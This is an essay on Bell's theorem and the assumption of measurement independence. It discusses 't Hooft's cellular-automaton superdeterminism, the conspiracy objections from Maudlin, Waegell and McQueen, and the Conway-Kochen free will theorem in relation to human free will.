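In the modern version of the experiment, an atom emits two photons, or particles of light, in opposite directions. Two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, each set a polarising filter to one of two angles. They record $+1$ if the photon passes through and $-1$ if the filter reflects it. Let $A$ and $A'$ be the results Alice would get at her two angles, and $B$ and $B'$ the results Bob would get at his. Suppose that each pair of photons has a hidden state $\lambda$ that fixes all four numbers. Then for every pair,

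$$AB + A'B + AB' - A'B' = B(A + A') + B'(A - A')$$

One bracket on the right is always 0 and the other is 2 or $-2$. The whole expression is therefore 2 or $-2$, and its average $S$ over many pairs cannot exceed 2.

Quantum mechanics predicts that if the filters are at angles $a$ and $b$, the average product of the two results is $\cos 2(a-b)$. Gerard 't Hooft's book *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2014) applies this formula with Alice's filter at 22.5° or −22.5° and Bob's at 0° or 45°. The first three averages are about 0.71 and the fourth is about −0.71, so $S = 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83. Experiments closely match the quantum prediction.

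Alice and Bob can each use only one angle per photon, so the four averages come from four different groups of pairs. The limit of 2 applies to them only if all the groups contain the same mixture of hidden states. If $\rho(\lambda)$ is the share of pairs in state $\lambda$, and $\rho(\lambda \mid a,b)$ is the share among pairs measured at settings $a$ and $b$, the requirement is

$$\rho(\lambda \mid a,b) = \rho(\lambda)$$

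Physicists call this statistical independence, measurement independence or, more confusingly, "free choice". *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) lists it alongside two other assumptions. Together, those two imply that neither the setting nor the result on one side affects the result on the other.

Without independence, the limit no longer holds. Suppose the source could match each pair of photons to the settings that Alice and Bob will use. It could send photons that give $+1$ on both sides for the first three combinations, and photons that give $+1$ and $-1$ for the fourth. Every term would then contribute $+1$, making $S$ equal to 4. *The Bell Experiment, Monadically* (2026) expresses this in code, with a routine that takes the settings as input and picks the hidden state. Choosing the settings at random makes no difference, because the routine still receives them.

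Waegell and McQueen describe independence as the assumption that random sampling gives representative samples, as in a medical trial that assigns treatments by coin toss. Determined choices can also satisfy this assumption. Bell considered a machine that chooses settings according to whether the millionth digit of some number is odd or even. The digit determines the setting, but there is no obvious reason why the digit would be connected with the photons.

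In *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, Waegell (2026) agrees that measurement settings and photons can be independent in a deterministic theory, even if they share causes in the distant past. Bohmian mechanics, as physicists usually understand it, keeps this independence and lets distant particles influence each other. But Waegell thinks defenders of Bohmian mechanics and many worlds still have to show how settings and particles come to have separate states, since both theories describe everything with wave functions that may not divide into independent parts.

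### 't Hooft's automaton

't Hooft keeps determinism and rejects independence. He proposes that the world is fundamentally a cellular automaton, perhaps with time steps as short as $10^{-43}$ seconds, whose cells always have definite states. In his view, wave functions help physicists calculate what the automaton will probably do, but most do not describe states it could be in.

't Hooft's simplest example is a cogwheel with three positions, which moves from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. In the mathematics of quantum mechanics, it has three evenly spaced energy levels, like a certain kind of atom in a weak magnetic field. So a deterministic machine can match a quantum system at every tick. But *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* concedes that nobody has found an automaton that reproduces all known particles. 't Hooft's method also normally requires a rule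 that can run backwards. The rule of Conway's Life can't, but the variant in which each grid depends on the previous two can.

If the world is an automaton, Alice and Bob are patterns in it, and their choices have causes going back to the Big Bang. In *On the Free-Will Postulate in Quantum Mechanics*, 't Hooft compares changing a filter's setting to moving Mercury. Mercury could not be elsewhere in its orbit now unless the solar system's whole past, including Pluto's motion, had been different. Likewise, he argues, Alice could not have chosen another setting unless the past had been different, and a different past would probably have produced different photons.

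An opponent once tried to make this look absurd by imagining that Alice and Bob each carry a caged mouse and set their filters according to whether it has produced an odd or even number of droppings. The source would apparently have to take account of the mice in advance. 't Hooft responded by calculating the connection this would require. If $c$ is the photons' hidden direction of polarisation, the distribution

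$$W(c \mid a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert \sin(4c - 2a - 2b) \rvert$$

gives exactly the quantum averages. With both filters at 0°, a hidden direction of 22.5° is among the most common. If Bob's filter is at 45° instead, that direction never occurs. Yet any two of the three angles are uncorrelated, so someone who could see the hidden direction and knew only Alice's setting would notice nothing unusual.

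't Hooft found this function by working backwards from the quantum prediction, not by running an automaton. In *Free Will in the Theory of Everything* (2017), he explains why nature would follow it by proposing a conservation law under which a real state of the automaton always leads to another real state, never to one of the mixtures that exist only in calculations. He argues that a photon unsuited to the filter it eventually meets would be such a mixture, so the source could not have emitted it. He considers this no more of a conspiracy than the conservation of angular momentum.

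But a different setting does not by itself require different photons. In a reversible automaton, we can take the state of the world while the photons are in flight, change only the cells that record Alice's setting, and run the rule backwards. This gives a complete past that obeys the rule and leads to the same photons with the other setting. 't Hooft is right that the past would have been different. But to explain the quantum results, he also needs such histories to be absent or rare. The rule alone does not ensure this, so his explanation also requires a special initial state of the world.

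### What 't Hooft puts in place of free will

John Conway, who invented the Game of Life, once told an interviewer that he believed he was free to drink his coffee or throw it across the room. 't Hooft replies that whatever Conway does has roots in the past, but that no computer could predict it because no machine built from nature's parts can compute events faster than they happen. 't Hooft sees no need for more free will than this, but Conway meant more than being unpredictable in practice.

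For physics, 't Hooft replaces the experimenter's free will with the "unconstrained initial state". A good theory must give a believable account of what would follow from any initial state, even though the world had only one. The Game of Life meets this condition because its rule applies to every grid. But the freedom to choose the initial state belongs to someone studying the theory, not to Alice, who is part of the world it describes.

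The condition also fits badly with 't Hooft's explanation of Bell's theorem. If every starting state is acceptable, that includes states that lead to the wrong combinations of photons and settings. He can say that these states are improbable, but he then has to justify the probabilities. *Classical Demons and Quantum Angels* (2007) goes further and argues that his condition conflicts with logic, freedom and experiment.

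### The charge of conspiracy

Physicists call theories like this superdeterministic, a term Hossenfelder and Palmer use for deterministic theories without action at a distance in which settings and hidden states are not independent. In 1976, Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser objected that one can always suppose that something in the shared past controlled an experimenter's random choices. They argued that if scientists took this seriously, they could dismiss the result of any experiment.

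The philosopher Tim Maudlin compares superdeterminists to a spokesman for the tobacco industry. The spokesman first says that some hidden factor makes people both smoke and develop cancer. When an experiment that assigns mice to groups by coin toss shows that smoke gives them cancer, he says that the tosses happened to put all the cancer-prone mice in the group exposed to smoke.

Experimenters have tried to make such a connection less plausible. One team set its filters using light that left distant quasars billions of years earlier, and another used choices made by about 100,000 people playing a video game. Hossenfelder and Palmer answer that no such result can show which of Bell's assumptions is false. They are right, because the quasars and the photon source still share a past in the early universe, and the players' choices also have causes.

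Hossenfelder and Palmer also argue that giving up independence need not make a theory useless. A theory explains its data if calculating the results takes less information than listing them. If a superdeterminist had to write every result into the starting state, the theory would explain nothing, but a simple law might produce the same correlations. Bell thought it implausible that a tiny change in a random-number generator would make a difference to the photons. Hossenfelder and Palmer reply that two worlds that look almost identical to us may be far apart according to the right theory, or one of them may be impossible.

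Hossenfelder and Palmer think the tobacco comparison fails because independence could hold for mice and volunteers without holding for quantum particles. They also say that particles measured at one setting in January need not differ statistically from those measured at another in February; we just cannot infer what February's particles would have done at January's setting. But if each hidden state fixed a result for every setting and the mixture of states were always the same, $S$ could not exceed 2. To avoid this limit, they have to deny that there are always facts about the measurements nobody made.

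This defence does not satisfy Waegell and McQueen. Alice's experience leads her to think she could use either setting on the photons that reach her, but a superdeterministic theory implies that she often could not. They call this a conspiracy because her experience would systematically mislead her, even if a simple law produced the correlations.

They do not agree that superdeterminism would ruin all of science, though. The same coin could assign patients in a drug trial and choose settings in a Bell experiment, yet give representative samples only in the trial. But anyone who claims this happens should explain why. They call superdeterminism "pre-scientific" because it so far consists mainly of simple models without convincing tests.

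In *The Burden of Fundamentality*, Cafiero, Molinari and Hance (2026) object to a common explanation for the exception, that the hidden variables belong to an undiscovered theory of everything. They argue that scientists have to show that a theory is fundamental and cannot just assume it to deflect criticism. The objection is notable because Hance has developed models of this kind with Hossenfelder and Palmer. The paper counts 't Hooft's automaton among the more ambitious attempts to build such a fundamental theory, but the theory it criticizes in detail is Palmer's invariant set theory.

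I think the critics of superdeterminism have the better case for now, though nobody has shown that it is impossible. Its defenders have not yet derived the required correlations from a simple law and a plausible starting state. Such a derivation would greatly weaken the charge of conspiracy.

### The free will theorem

Conway was also an author of a theorem that seems to turn 't Hooft's argument around. In Conway and Kochen, in *The Free Will Theorem*, he and Simon Kochen argue that if experimenters have even a little free will, elementary particles have some too. Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, prove a stronger version from three assumptions about spin, a quantum property of particles:

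- **SPIN:** if someone measures the squared spin of a certain kind of particle in three perpendicular directions, the results are two 1s and a 0, in some order.
- **TWIN:** physicists can prepare two such particles so that they give the same result whenever the direction is the same.
- **MIN:** two distant experimenters can freely choose their directions, and neither choice affects the other particle's result.

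The theorem also uses an earlier result by Kochen and Ernst Specker. They showed that for certain sets of directions, nobody can assign a 0 or a 1 to every direction so that each perpendicular triple has exactly one 0. Conway and Kochen use a set of 33 directions found by Asher Peres. Their argument, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

1. Suppose the past, together with the experimenters' choices, fixes how each particle responds.
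2. Bob measures his particle in one of the 33 directions, $w$. By MIN, his result cannot depend on Alice's choice, so with the past held fixed it is some function $f(w)$.
3. Alice measures her particle in three perpendicular directions, $x$, $y$ and $z$. By TWIN, her results must be $f(x)$, $f(y)$ and $f(z)$.
4. By SPIN, these must be two 1s and a 0 for every triple she could choose.
5. So $f$ assigns a 0 or a 1 to all 33 directions in the way that Kochen and Specker proved impossible.

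Conway and Kochen call a choice "free" if it is not a function of the past. They conclude that the particles' responses are free in exactly the same sense. This conclusion is less surprising than it sounds, because the theorem assumes that the experimenters' choices are undetermined. A determinist can reject that assumption, and Conway and Kochen accept that determinism is formally consistent.

Conway and Kochen call compatibilism "now unnecessary", because quantum mechanics has replaced the deterministic physics that made it seem attractive. But compatibilists need not believe in determinism, so evidence against determinism does not refute their view. They also deny that a choice must be independent of the past to be free, so they can accept the proof while rejecting Conway and Kochen's use of the word "free".

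*Constraints on determinism* (2014) restates the theorem as a conflict between determinism, freedom, the results of the experiment and the assumption that one side's setting does not affect the other side's result. In this version, the state of the world determines the settings as well as the results, so "freedom" can only mean that the settings can vary independently of the particles. A determinist can keep this freedom by allowing distant influences, as in Bohmian mechanics.

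Conway and Kochen suggest that the freedom of particles may ultimately explain our own, though they admit that nobody understands the connection. They argue that the particles' freedom is not mere randomness, because the two particles' responses are linked. But a link between distant particles gives a person no more control over a decision than a single random event does, so the luck objection still applies.

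### Independent settings and free agents

Waegell and McQueen argue that superdeterminism threatens free will more than ordinary determinism does, which many philosophers deny. Suppose Alice uses one setting to measure a group of photons. According to some superdeterministic theories, if she had chosen the other setting, she would have measured different photons. She therefore could not have used the other setting on the photons she actually measured, even if she had wanted to. If free will requires the ability to do otherwise, as many compatibilists believe, she lacks a freedom that she would have in an ordinary deterministic world. On accounts like Frankfurt's, which do not require that ability, she may be just as free in both worlds.

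How much this matters depends on why the other setting was unavailable. If the photons would have been different had she chosen it, Alice could still have turned the filter whichever way she decided, much as a diner can order fish even if a different waiter would have brought it. She loses something more important if the photons' hidden state prevents her from choosing that setting. Waegell gives an example in which an agent picks a setting half the time overall but cannot pick it when the particles are in a certain state.

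Waegell and McQueen illustrate such theories with goblins, imaginary creatures that stand in for an unknown physical mechanism. Some goblins change the photons to suit Alice, while others change Alice to suit the photons. We can compare both cases with two in which there are no goblins:

| How the filter gets its setting | Is the setting independent of the photons? | Does Alice's own deliberation decide it? |
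|---|---|---|
| Alice decides, and nothing links her choice to the photons | yes | yes |
| Alice decides, and a goblin predicts her choice and prepares the photons to suit it | no | yes |
| Someone tosses a coin and forces Alice to use the setting it selects | yes | no |
| A goblin inspects the photons and tampers with Alice's brain to suit them | no | no |

All four cases could occur in a deterministic world. Bell's theorem requires a "yes" in the first column, whether a person, a mouse or a machine sets the filter. Compatibilists care about the second column. If determinism is true, an incompatibilist would say that Alice is unfree in all four cases, including the two in which her settings are suitable for testing quantum mechanics.
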